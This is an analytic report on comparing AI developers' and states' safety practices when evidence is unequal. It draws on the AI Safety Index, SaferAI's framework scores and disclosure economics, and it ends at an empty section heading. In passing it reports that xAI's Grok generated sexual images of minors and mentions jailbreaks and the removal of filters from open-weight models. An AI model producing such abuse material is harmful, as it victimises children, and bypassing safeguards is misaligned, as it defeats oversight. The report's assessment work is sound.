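# Comparing the safety standards of AI developers and states when information is unequal

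## What is compared, and who can see what

Comparative assessment of AI safety means judging AI developers, or states, against each other by how well they control the risks of advanced AI. A developer is a company or laboratory that trains advanced AI models. An assessor is whoever makes the comparison, such as a research group, company, auditor or government institute. The reasons for comparing are mostly practical. A buyer has to choose between two models, a regulator with a small staff has to decide which company to look at first, and a company or government considering holding back wants to know whether its rivals would do the same.

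All of them face the difficulty that each party controls most of the evidence about itself. A developer knows what data it trained on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model performed on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of this information never leaves the company. Some of this secrecy is justified, since companies protect their intellectual property and their lead over competitors this way, and a detailed account of how a safeguard works can help someone bypass it. So an assessor can't treat withheld information as proof of a problem or assume that it is harmless.

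### Four things that go by the name of safety

Much confusion in this field comes from using one word for how a model behaves in tests, what a developer does, what a developer promises, and what a state requires and enforces. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains material on all four. It is a report card on nine companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk.

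Model behaviour is the easiest to quantify. Testers send a model a fixed set of prompts and score the answers. HELM Safety, a benchmark from Stanford University, combines five such sets on a scale from 0 to 1, including tests of social bias and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). The result depends on which safeguards against misuse were switched on. Developers either train these into the model or add them around it, for instance as filters that block dangerous questions before they reach the model. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the user can leave the filters out. A good score for the version on the developer's own website is then weak evidence of how a copy run by a criminal would behave.

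A developer's safety practices extend well beyond any one model. They include whether it looks for dangerous capabilities before release, whether it lets outsiders look, how it protects the parameters from theft, and how it responds when someone gets hurt. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company runs many systems, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An assessor can correctly find the flagship product well controlled and still miss a riskier system at the same company.

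Developers make most of their promises in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they will do when a threshold is reached. Five of the nine companies in the index had one (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). A promise is evidence of what a developer intends, which can change. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they came near a red line.

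For states, it matters whether officials can enforce what the law demands. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both provide for confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks that large developers find in their internal use of AI. But only the New York act makes those developers file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it every two years, which gives the state a list of the companies that owe it reports. California has no such register, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), and assumes that its regulators will work out for themselves which companies the law covers.

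A party can do very well on one of these and badly on another. Alibaba's model Qwen3.6-max-preview had the highest HELM Safety average in the index, 0.98, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (0.97) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (0.96). The same index gave Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety frameworks, since it has published none, and an F for risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities and outside checks on that testing. These results don't contradict each other. The benchmark measured how the model answered a set of prompts, while the F reflects how little public evidence there is that Alibaba has measured what its models could do in the wrong hands. (A lead of 0.01 is also too thin to build a ranking on.)

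A government's rules and its companies' conduct can also differ. The Future of Life Institute calls the European Union a leader in AI safety regulation but ranks Mistral, the top European company, last of the nine companies it grades. A customer who buys from Mistral because Europe is strict has mistaken European regulation for the company's own conduct. Company grades can also reflect government rules. The institute says that the ratings of Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies.

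### Hidden facts and hidden actions

Information is asymmetric when one party knows something relevant that the other cannot observe. *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of CORE Econ's economics textbook, distinguishes two forms. In the first, a characteristic of the thing on offer is hidden (a hidden fact, or "hidden attribute" in the textbook's wording). In the second, one party's actions are hidden.

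The classic case of a hidden fact is the used car, which the economist George Akerlof analysed in 1970. CORE Econ uses an example of ten cars, worth $0, $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $9,000 to their owners. Each owner will sell for anything above half the car's value. Buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they offer at most the average value of the cars sold the day before, which starts at $4,500. The owner of the $9,000 car needs more than that and withdraws. The remaining nine cars average $4,000, so the next day's price falls to $4,000 and the owner of the $8,000 car withdraws too. The average then drops to $3,500, and so on until only the worthless car is left. Economists call this adverse selection. Real markets don't collapse this neatly, but sellers of good products still tend to leave when buyers can't see quality and so won't pay for it.

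Brundage and colleagues expect the same of AI. A careful developer spends money on safety, while a careless one can make similar claims without spending as much. A comparison would help if it showed how careful each developer is, but it would make the problem worse if it rewarded well-written claims.

A developer may know things about an AI model that a buyer doesn't, such as whether it can write a working cyberattack once its refusals are removed. The developer may have tested a version without refusals, while the buyer has used only the version that refuses. The comparison with a used car is limited because the car's owner knows what it is worth, whereas a developer may not fully know what its own model can do. If the developer told the buyer everything it knew, they would have the same information, but it could still be incomplete.

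Hidden actions cause problems when an action is burdensome for the party that should take it and nobody else can observe or prove whether that party took it. For example, an insurer can't tell whether a car was stolen because the owner left it unlocked or because the owner was unlucky. Similarly, testing an AI model before use takes time and may delay its launch, but if the launch causes no disaster, outsiders can't tell whether the company ran the promised test or skipped it and was lucky.

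Outsiders can't find out when a model's safety tests finished, for example, unless the company discloses it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their safety tests only after the company's own staff were using the model broadly. The institute's evidence sheet lists Meta's tests as finishing before broad internal use, and marks Anthropic and Google DeepMind as "not specified". But the body of the same report names OpenAI as the only company to disclose the timing, so even a careful assessor can lose track of which companies have told it what.

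The two forms require different evidence. An assessor can uncover a hidden fact about a model by testing it, but needs dated records or accounts from people who were there to establish whether a company ran a particular test before or after launch.

### A ladder of evidence

The evidence open to an assessor can be put in order by how little it depends on the word of the party under assessment.

The bottom level consists of public statements: safety frameworks, blog posts, testimony to legislatures, and the system cards that developers issue with new models. Hardly anyone who reads them can check whether they are true. The Future of Life Institute worked mainly from such material and says it must assume official reports are truthful. It did not try to grade how well companies protect their model parameters, because companies rarely disclose this.

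Answers to a questionnaire are better evidence because the assessor chooses the questions. They can reveal details such as the timing of OpenAI's outside tests. But the assessor still has to take the company's word for them, and a company can decline to answer. The institute emailed 35 questions in April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

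An assessor can observe a product's behavior directly through a public interface, by sending prompts and recording the outputs as any customer could. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had no more access than this at the end of 2025. These tests cover only released products with their filters running, and the company can change the product the following week.

Deeper access can mean a version of the model without refusal training or with the filters off, or a view of the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. OpenAI reported giving some testers of GPT-5.5 a version without refusal training, and Google DeepMind reported switching off the relevant filters for testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro. At both companies, the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability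 Evaluations* (2026), nobody from outside had yet tried full access to the parameters and internal computations of a closed model, although this kind of access has been the most useful for finding harmful behaviour in open models. A graduate student with enough hardware can therefore study the inside of an open-weight model more closely than any outside evaluator had studied a closed one, though the downloaded weights contain no information about how the company behaves.

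The highest level of access is to internal records: training logs, accounts of how the company used its computing power, board minutes, incident files and interviews with staff. Most questions about hidden actions can be settled only with this access. Regulators in other industries routinely have it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) lists drug inspectors who enter factories, tax authorities who demand accounts and antitrust officials who subpoena commercial documents. The same paper warns that AI firms might be able to manipulate what they hand over, much as banks tend to game stress tests, so even reviewers with this access still depend on the other party. Brundage and colleagues want audits (independent checks that use non-public information) to become routine, but they expect the forms of audit feasible today to catch mistakes more reliably than deliberate deception.

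The table shows what each kind of assessor can usually see. It draws mainly on Brundage and colleagues and on what companies told the Future of Life Institute about their testers.

| Assessor | Usual evidence | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Public statements and everyday use of the product | Can run open-weight models in full |
| Research groups | Public statements, questionnaires, tests through the public interface | A few get early or deeper access, on the developer's terms |
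| Auditors and contracted testers | Deeper access to one model, typically for weeks | Internal records only in a few early cases; often paid by the developer |
| Governments | Deeper access through the UK and US testing institutes; confidential reports under some laws | Institutes depend on the developers' cooperation |
| Rival companies | Public statements and the public interface | OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems |
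| Rival states | Public statements and the public interface | Unlikely to grant each other deep access |

Governments can see less than one might expect. A regulator can't independently find out which systems a company runs only internally, what they can do or how staff use them. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a regulator needs facts about a company's computing power and models to show that a law applies to it, but has no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. Rival states can see even less, and verification between them (confirming a claim without relying on the other side's word) is a separate problem.

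### The same criteria, but not the same evidence

Using the same criteria means asking every party the same question and scoring the answers by the same rule. Having the same quality of evidence means that the evidence behind each answer is about equally reliable. An assessor can set the criteria alone, but getting equal evidence requires the parties' cooperation, and some cooperate more than others. Unequal evidence plays a part in nearly every unfair comparison between developers or between states.

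The Future of Life Institute applied one search protocol and one set of evidence standards to all nine companies. One of its questions was whether independent experts had tested the model before release. For OpenAI, the evidence sheet names the testers and describes their access, their payment and their right to publish. For Z.ai, it records the company's answer that it had commissioned no such tests. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the entry is "no public mention". All four companies got an F for risk assessment overall, although the institute did not know whether the last three had commissioned such tests. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

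Thin evidence does not always push a score in the same direction, which makes it hard for an assessor to correct for. Silence on testing contributed to some companies' F grades. On whistleblowing, where the public record on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral was just as thin, some reviewers found little to evaluate and others pointed out that no cases of retaliation had come to light. A company that few journalists follow will have fewer reported scandals, however it treats its staff. Disclosure can also draw criticism. OpenAI received a public recommendation to test before broad internal use after it answered frankly about the timing of its outside tests. A company could avoid that criticism by leaving the question blank.

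Even a benchmark that applies the same criterion to every company can score one of them on different evidence. The HELM Safety scores in the index include a 0.00 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on BBQ, the test of social bias. Gemini's overall average is given as 0.87, which is correct only if the zero is left out, while the averages for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are correct only if all five tests are included. The zero is probably a missing or unreadable result, not a real score. If it had been counted, Gemini would have averaged about 0.70, near the bottom with Mistral's 0.67.

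An assessor therefore has to write one standard, grade the published evidence against it, decide how to score missing information, test the models on equal terms, and then try to obtain what the developers have not published. Next, the assessor has to compare the rules and institutions of states, then verify what a rival state does. Finally, the assessor has to check their own work before anyone reports a ranking.

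## Writing one standard and grading companies against it

An assessor should write the standard before reading the evidence, because otherwise the criteria tend to follow whatever the best-documented company publishes. Two assessments show what this takes. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve safety frameworks against a detailed checklist. The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies for its AI Safety Index. The two groups made different choices at nearly every step and ranked some companies in a different order.

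### Choices to make before grading

The assessor has to decide whether to grade a model, a company or a document. The tracker described in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) grades models. It found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), with open-weight models doing worst. The AI Safety Index grades companies, so it can cover whistleblowing policies and other practices that no test of a model would reveal. According to *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026), that makes it more useful for judging how vendors govern themselves than for ranking products.

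SaferAI grades companies' documents, and its first round, in 2024, covered everything the companies had made public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for narrowing this to the safety frameworks alone: companies that publish a lot have more chances to earn credit, and a research paper may describe something a company tried once and then dropped.

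The choice of criteria affects how companies rank. SaferAI gave Meta's framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%. The index scored Google DeepMind well above Meta, at 2.01 to 1.32, as did AI Lab Watch, another tracker of company practices, at 20% to 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each assessment counts. Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind gets credit in the other assessments for its safety research and the documentation it publishes with its models.

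Grading published frameworks also leaves out any company that hasn't published one. Mistral and five other companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to publish a framework and then didn't, so they are missing from SaferAI's table. Cohere kept the same promise and is at the bottom of the table with 8%, so anyone who saw only the table would think worse of Cohere than of Mistral.

The next step is to write the criteria, each with a rule for what earns which score. When only four companies had published a framework, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) set out seven criteria with grades from A to F. Stelling and colleagues object that a broad criterion such as "robustness" leaves open which practices would satisfy it. They use narrower criteria, such as whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept for each kind of risk. On that criterion, Meta got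 75% because it lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

Criteria should also stay the same from one round to the next. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 criteria from the previous edition of its index and added two to the Current Harms section, on safety incidents and military use. A company's grade in that section can therefore change between editions even if the company has changed nothing.

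An assessor can report how good each party is or only how the parties rank. Ranks are easier to remember, and journalists like them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But a company's rank can rise while its score falls. Between the Future of Life Institute's two latest editions, Alibaba Cloud climbed from eighth to sixth while its score dropped from 0.98 to 0.87. Z.ai stayed fifth but lost about 20% of its score. In the Winter 2025 edition, the companies in fourth to eighth place were all within 0.19 points of each other, so very small differences decided their order.

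Ranks also don't show a decline that all parties share. According to Stelling and colleagues, both OpenAI's framework and the Anthropic framework they assessed include clauses that allow the company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has already released something equally dangerous without them. If every company used such a clause, standards could fall everywhere without changing the ranking.

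The level of a score also depends on the standard used. SaferAI, which compares AI companies with what is normal in nuclear power and aviation, gave Anthropic's framework 34%. The index's reviewers gave the framework a B-, although the institute took its criteria for that part from SaferAI. The reviewers were also grading a newer version, which some of them considered weaker.

The assessor then either fixes the weights in advance, as SaferAI did, or leaves them to each grader, as in the index. Finally, the assessor chooses the graders. SaferAI used its own researchers and a checklist, so readers can retrace every score. The institute used senior outside experts, who may notice things that no checklist mentions, but their reasoning is harder to follow.

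### Exchanging the names

Assessors can write a clear rule and still apply it more strictly to one party than to another. To test for this, an assessor can put company B's name on the evidence about company A and grade it again. If the grade changes, either the assessor is biased or there is a relevant difference between the companies that the rule doesn't mention. In the second case, the difference belongs in the rule, and the assessor has to check it for every party.

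The index's treatment of military work seems to fail this test. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, and xAI and Mistral also seek defence partnerships. Yet the Future of Life Institute writes that its reviewers explicitly considered military work only for Anthropic. xAI has committed to military deployment "without ideological constraints", and the reviewers probably would not have ignored that phrase if it had come from Anthropic.

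The reviewers could answer that press reports link Anthropic's technology to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. That difference is relevant, but the rule is then about reported harm in war. The assessor should write it that way and search for such reports about all nine companies.

The test also shows which rules depend on a company's past. Suppose two companies have identical frameworks today, but one promised more a year ago. They get the same grade if the rule is about the current level of commitment, but the one that promised more gets a lower grade if the rule is about the direction of change. Either rule can be fair if the assessor chooses it beforehand. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Mistral can't be accused of weakening its framework because it doesn't have one,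 which is one reason to keep the two rules separate.

An assessor can remove the company names from a set of quotations and give them to a second grader. This works less well for famous documents, which an expert will recognise. The test also can't detect a bad criterion. A rule that credited only policies published in English would pass, since the assessor could apply it identically to every company, but it would put Chinese companies at a disadvantage.

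### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions, each of which counts for a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds risks, including ones nobody has listed yet, and how it works out the way they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurable thresholds follow from that.
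- Risk treatment covers the protections themselves, such as security against theft of the model and safeguards against misuse.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who checks the decision and what the company tells outsiders.

The researchers scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends because they thought it more important to distinguish no mention from a bare mention than to make fine distinctions in the middle. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. SaferAI published the quotations and reasons behind all 780 scores (65 criteria for each of twelve companies).

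| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
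| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best existing practices combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The companies were especially weak on stating how much risk they accept. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm would be too high. No company sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Almost none commits to looking for kinds of risk it doesn't already know about. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%.

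For the last row, Stelling and colleagues imagined a company that matches the highest score any of the twelve achieved on each criterion. With the usual weights, it scores 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where it scores 75% and the median company 20%. Companies will find it harder to call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already put it in writing. However, one company might not be able to adopt all of these commitments at once, and a company that did would still fall far short of the standard SaferAI borrowed from other industries.

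Readers may also see a figure of about 51% for this composite. The 2026 revision of the paper gives 54% as the total, but it gives the composite's score in risk analysis and evaluation as 39% in the main tables, 30% in the text and 28% in a detailed table. The four dimensions average 54% with the 39% and 51% with the 28%. The 28% can't be right, because it equals OpenAI's own score in that dimension, and OpenAI didn't have the best score on every criterion. Meta scored higher on describing the risks it won't accept, and Google DeepMind scored higher on giving reasons for its thresholds. The 28% is probably left over from an earlier draft.

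The study measures written commitments, so it will underrate a company with careful engineers and a thin document, and overrate one that writes well but doesn't follow through. xAI's framework, for example, committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released its model Grok 4 without the usual report. The study also scores companies on whether a commitment exists, not on how good it is. A company can earn a high score for a clear danger threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that no model reaches it before release.

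SaferAI gave its highest score to Anthropic's framework of May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also helped G42, the company in third place, write its framework, as the paper discloses. The help may simply have made the framework better, but a grader who helped write a framework will also find it easier to recognise what it is meant to do.

### The AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 edition of the index is the fourth and latest. The Future of Life Institute chose companies based on a public leaderboard of model capabilities, continued investment in frontier models, and region, since it wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had dropped out of the top ten at the time of selection.

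The index has 37 criteria, which the institute calls indicators, in six domains. Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers testing for dangerous capabilities. Current Harms (9) covers benchmark results, privacy, watermarking and incident records. Safety Frameworks (4) uses SaferAI's four dimensions. Existential Safety (4) covers companies' plans for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance and Accountability (4) covers company structure and whistleblowing. Information Sharing (10) covers transparency, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

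The institute's staff compiled a grading sheet for each domain from public material and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. The seven reviewers include machine-learning professors such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, governance specialists such as Robert Trager of Oxford, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score, on a scale where an A+ is 4.3, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

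| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
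| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Even the highest-ranked companies had large gaps. None of the nine companies had tested the flagship model under review in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on whether a model makes people better at causing harm. Almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations. The best grade in Existential Safety was a D+, and reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy". Those three ranked above the others because they had done more research and supported more outside researchers.

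Real incidents lowered some grades in Current Harms. xAI got an F there after reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of minors on a large scale. The institute considers this domain incomplete and describes good benchmark results as a minimum, since benchmarks miss harms such as self-harm linked to chatbots.

### How weights change the order

The overall score is the average of six domain scores, so each domain counts for a sixth of it. The institute says it set no fixed weights within a domain. If reviewers treat the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four in Existential Safety counts for about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing counts for less than 2%.

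The weights matter most in the lower half of the table. Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) are ahead of xAI (0.65) overall. But a regulator that cares only about whether companies test for dangerous capabilities and have a plan for what they find would count only Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks. The same grades would then put xAI ahead. It has a D- (0.7) and a D (1.0), which average 0.85, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each have an F (0) and a D- (0.7), which average 0.35.

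Rounding doesn't explain this. The institute appears to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ even though it is closer to the 2.7 needed for a B-, and xAI's 0.65 became an F even though a D- needs only 0.7. If the institute rounded the domain grades the same way, the true average for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would be between 0.35 and just under 0.85, while xAI's would be at least 0.85.

Z.ai has a higher letter grade than xAI in only one domain, Current Harms (C- versus F). A school choosing a chatbot for its pupils has good reason to weight that domain heavily. The regulator in the example has less reason to, and each can defend its ranking.

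Other parts of the table don't depend on the domain weights. Google DeepMind, in third place, has a better grade in every domain than each of the six companies below it, and so do Anthropic and OpenAI. No set of weights could therefore move any of the lower six into the top three. An assessor can check for this kind of dominance in a few minutes and then report the stable groups with more confidence than the exact ranks.

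First place is less secure when the same check is applied to Stelling and colleagues' figures. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one percentage point because of its high governance score. OpenAI averages about 33% on the other three dimensions, and Anthropic averages about 29%.

### Objections to the index

The seven reviewers choose their own weights, so they may be applying seven different standards. The Future of Life Institute says it wanted experts to emphasise what they consider most important, and admits that this is in tension with consistency. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects broad agreement or the average of an A and an F.

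This makes small differences meaningless. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade by one step, say from D- to D, the domain score would rise by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01, which is the whole difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute could publish the range of grades for each company and still keep the reviewers anonymous. Fixed weights wouldn't remove judgement either, since SaferAI chose its weights based on what its researchers thought important.

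Others may distrust a grader that campaigns on the issue. Some of the institute's indicators reward agreement with a political position. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A company could oppose such a ban and still be very careful.

The institute responds that outside experts do the grading and that it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. This does more to keep the grading impartial than the choice of what to grade, because the institute still selects the indicators, the evidence and the panel. But this one indicator has a limited effect on the overall score. It is one of ten in a domain that makes up a sixth of the total, so with equal weights even a jump from F to A+ would add only about 0.07. That could change the order of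 Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud but would leave Mistral far below Anthropic.

Mistral made a different complaint, that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report carried by NDTV. Mistral makes open-weight models, and some criteria fit closed products better. For example, a company can monitor how people use a model on its own servers, but not a copy that someone has downloaded. The objection explains only part of the result, though. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also make open-weight models and scored higher, and a company that releases open weights can still publish a whistleblowing policy.

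The most serious objection is that the criteria reward Western publishing habits. American companies often explain their safety policies in long public documents, partly because their government has left much of safety policy to them. A Chinese company may do some of the same things because the law requires it, without ever writing a policy about them. The Future of Life Institute found in its Winter 2025 edition that Chinese rules on content labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

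The institute responded by describing the relevant Chinese rules in each domain's grading sheet, covering binding laws, local regulations, voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance. These descriptions are meant to keep reviewers from interpreting Chinese evidence with American or European assumptions. The Summer 2026 edition also listed relevant provisions from the EU's code of practice and from laws in California, New York and Illinois.

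The added material helps reviewers who don't know Chinese law, but the published method doesn't say how much credit a company should get for doing what the law requires. Obeying the law should earn the same credit in Beijing as in California. The Future of Life Institute tells Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to move beyond "passive deference to regulation", but it credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI for fuller frameworks that it notes were published as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

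Still, the five Western companies had produced documents that outsiders can hold them to, and the three Chinese companies had not. An assessor who thinks this difference is important can use separate criteria for the practice and the public document. The criterion for the practice could be whether a company must report serious incidents to a public authority, under the law or its own policy. A company could then earn full credit on that criterion without having published an incident policy.

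## Scoring what a party does not disclose

An assessor who finds no evidence on a criterion has to decide how to interpret the missing evidence, and the rule they choose can reverse a ranking. Economists have studied a version of this problem since about 1980. Their basic answer is that a buyer should treat a seller's silence about a product as bad news, but this depends on conditions that AI developers and states often don't meet.

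### Why silence can be bad news

In Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), good used cars disappear from the market because their owners can't prove how good they are. Suppose a trustworthy mechanic gives each of the ten owners in the earlier example a free certificate with the car's exact value, from $0 to $9,000. Each owner can show the certificate or hide it. Buyers at first assume that a car without a certificate is worth the average, $4,500, so the five owners whose cars are worth more show their certificates. The remaining five cars are worth $2,000 on average, so the owners of the $3,000 and $4,000 cars now gain by showing theirs. The average falls to $1,000, then to $500, until only the owner of the worthless car has nothing to gain from showing a certificate. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers still can't judge the cars themselves, but because sellers can prove quality,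 the good cars stay in the market and sellers disclose nearly all the information.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved a general version for a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but can't misstate them. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument a year earlier. The salesman can be as vague as he likes, but if he says, for instance, that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer will ask why he didn't say by how much.

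A seller can always disclose everything and have buyers value the product correctly, so no seller will make a report that leads buyers to undervalue it. Buyers who understand sellers' motives are right on average, so they could overvalue some products only if they undervalued others. Since they undervalue none, they value every product correctly. Buyers therefore learn everything that matters to the purchase.

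Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Someone reading a system card with ten test results could likewise assume that any omitted results are no better than the worst of the ten, at least if the tests are similar.

### Why developers and states stay silent for other reasons

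The argument requires that disclosure costs nothing, that the audience can check what the party discloses, and that the audience knows the party has the information. None of these conditions fully holds in AI.

The best evidence on the downsides of disclosure comes from a yearly study of how much companies publish about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), asked 100 questions about each of 13 companies. Anthropic answered 27 of them with the same statement, that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected the company's competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argued more specifically that details of its training data could help someone poison that data by planting harmful material in it, and that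 figures on computing power, combined with other facts, could help competitors or attackers reverse-engineer its approach.

Companies also have legal reasons not to disclose. Lawsuits over copyright discourage them from describing their training data, and a published list of a model's risks could help someone who sues after being harmed. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, which also serve as advertising. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

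An assessor can check a company's claim that it must keep something secret by looking for a similar company that has published the same thing. Eight of the companies described how they protect their models against theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for not answering other questions. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company can publish that level of detail with little or no harm to security. The comparison is weaker when the companies are very different. IBM answered every question about training data and computing power, but it estimates that the model it reported on cost only about $10 million to build, so it probably had less to protect than the companies with the largest models.

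Milgrom's salesman can't lie, because the buyer can see a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. Outsiders usually have no such check on a developer's account of its internal tests. If a careless company can publish the same reassuring statement as a careful one, then whether a company publishes or omits it is weak evidence of how careful the company is. An audit could let outsiders verify the developer's account.

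The third condition fails because outsiders often can't tell whether a company has bad test results or never ran the test. A company with bad results can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no results. The transparency index has a partial solution for information held by someone else, such as the energy use of a rented data centre. A company earns the point if it says it doesn't have the information and names the party that does. A safety assessor could likewise record "we did not run this test" separately from no answer. In the AI Safety Index, Z.ai gave that answer about outside tests and still got the same F as companies that gave no answer.

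Even when all three conditions hold, unravelling starts only if the audience penalises silence. The index offers some support for this. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points out of 100, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more questions because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. But all four business-focused companies also wrote their own reports for the index, which raises scores, so customer pressure may explain only part of the gap. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

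A company may also stay silent because it doesn't know what its audience wants to hear, a situation Bond and Zeng (2018) analyse. If a developer says that it scans conversations for questions about biological weapons, a regulator may be pleased, but a customer who values privacy may leave. The developer may therefore prefer to say nothing, even though the regulator would approve of its practice. Bond and Zeng also cite a study in which restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them, while those with fairly high ratings did, to stand out from lower-rated ones. A well-regarded AI company may likewise feel little need to prove itself.

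States have even stronger reasons for silence. A government that published its military AI's test failures would show rivals where to attack, and it would struggle to prove good results. Outsiders often don't know whether a military has run the tests. Silence about them is therefore very weak evidence in either direction. Silence is stronger evidence on questions that a state could answer with little effort or risk and that others could check, such as whether any public body has the power to inspect AI companies.

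The same distinction helps with developers. A company can easily publish its whistleblowing policy without revealing trade secrets, so one that hasn't probably doesn't have a good policy. Silence about exactly how a filter detects dangerous questions is much weaker evidence of a problem, because a careful company has reason to keep that private. The assessor should decide how much silence counts on each criterion before seeing which companies are silent.

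### Four rules for missing evidence

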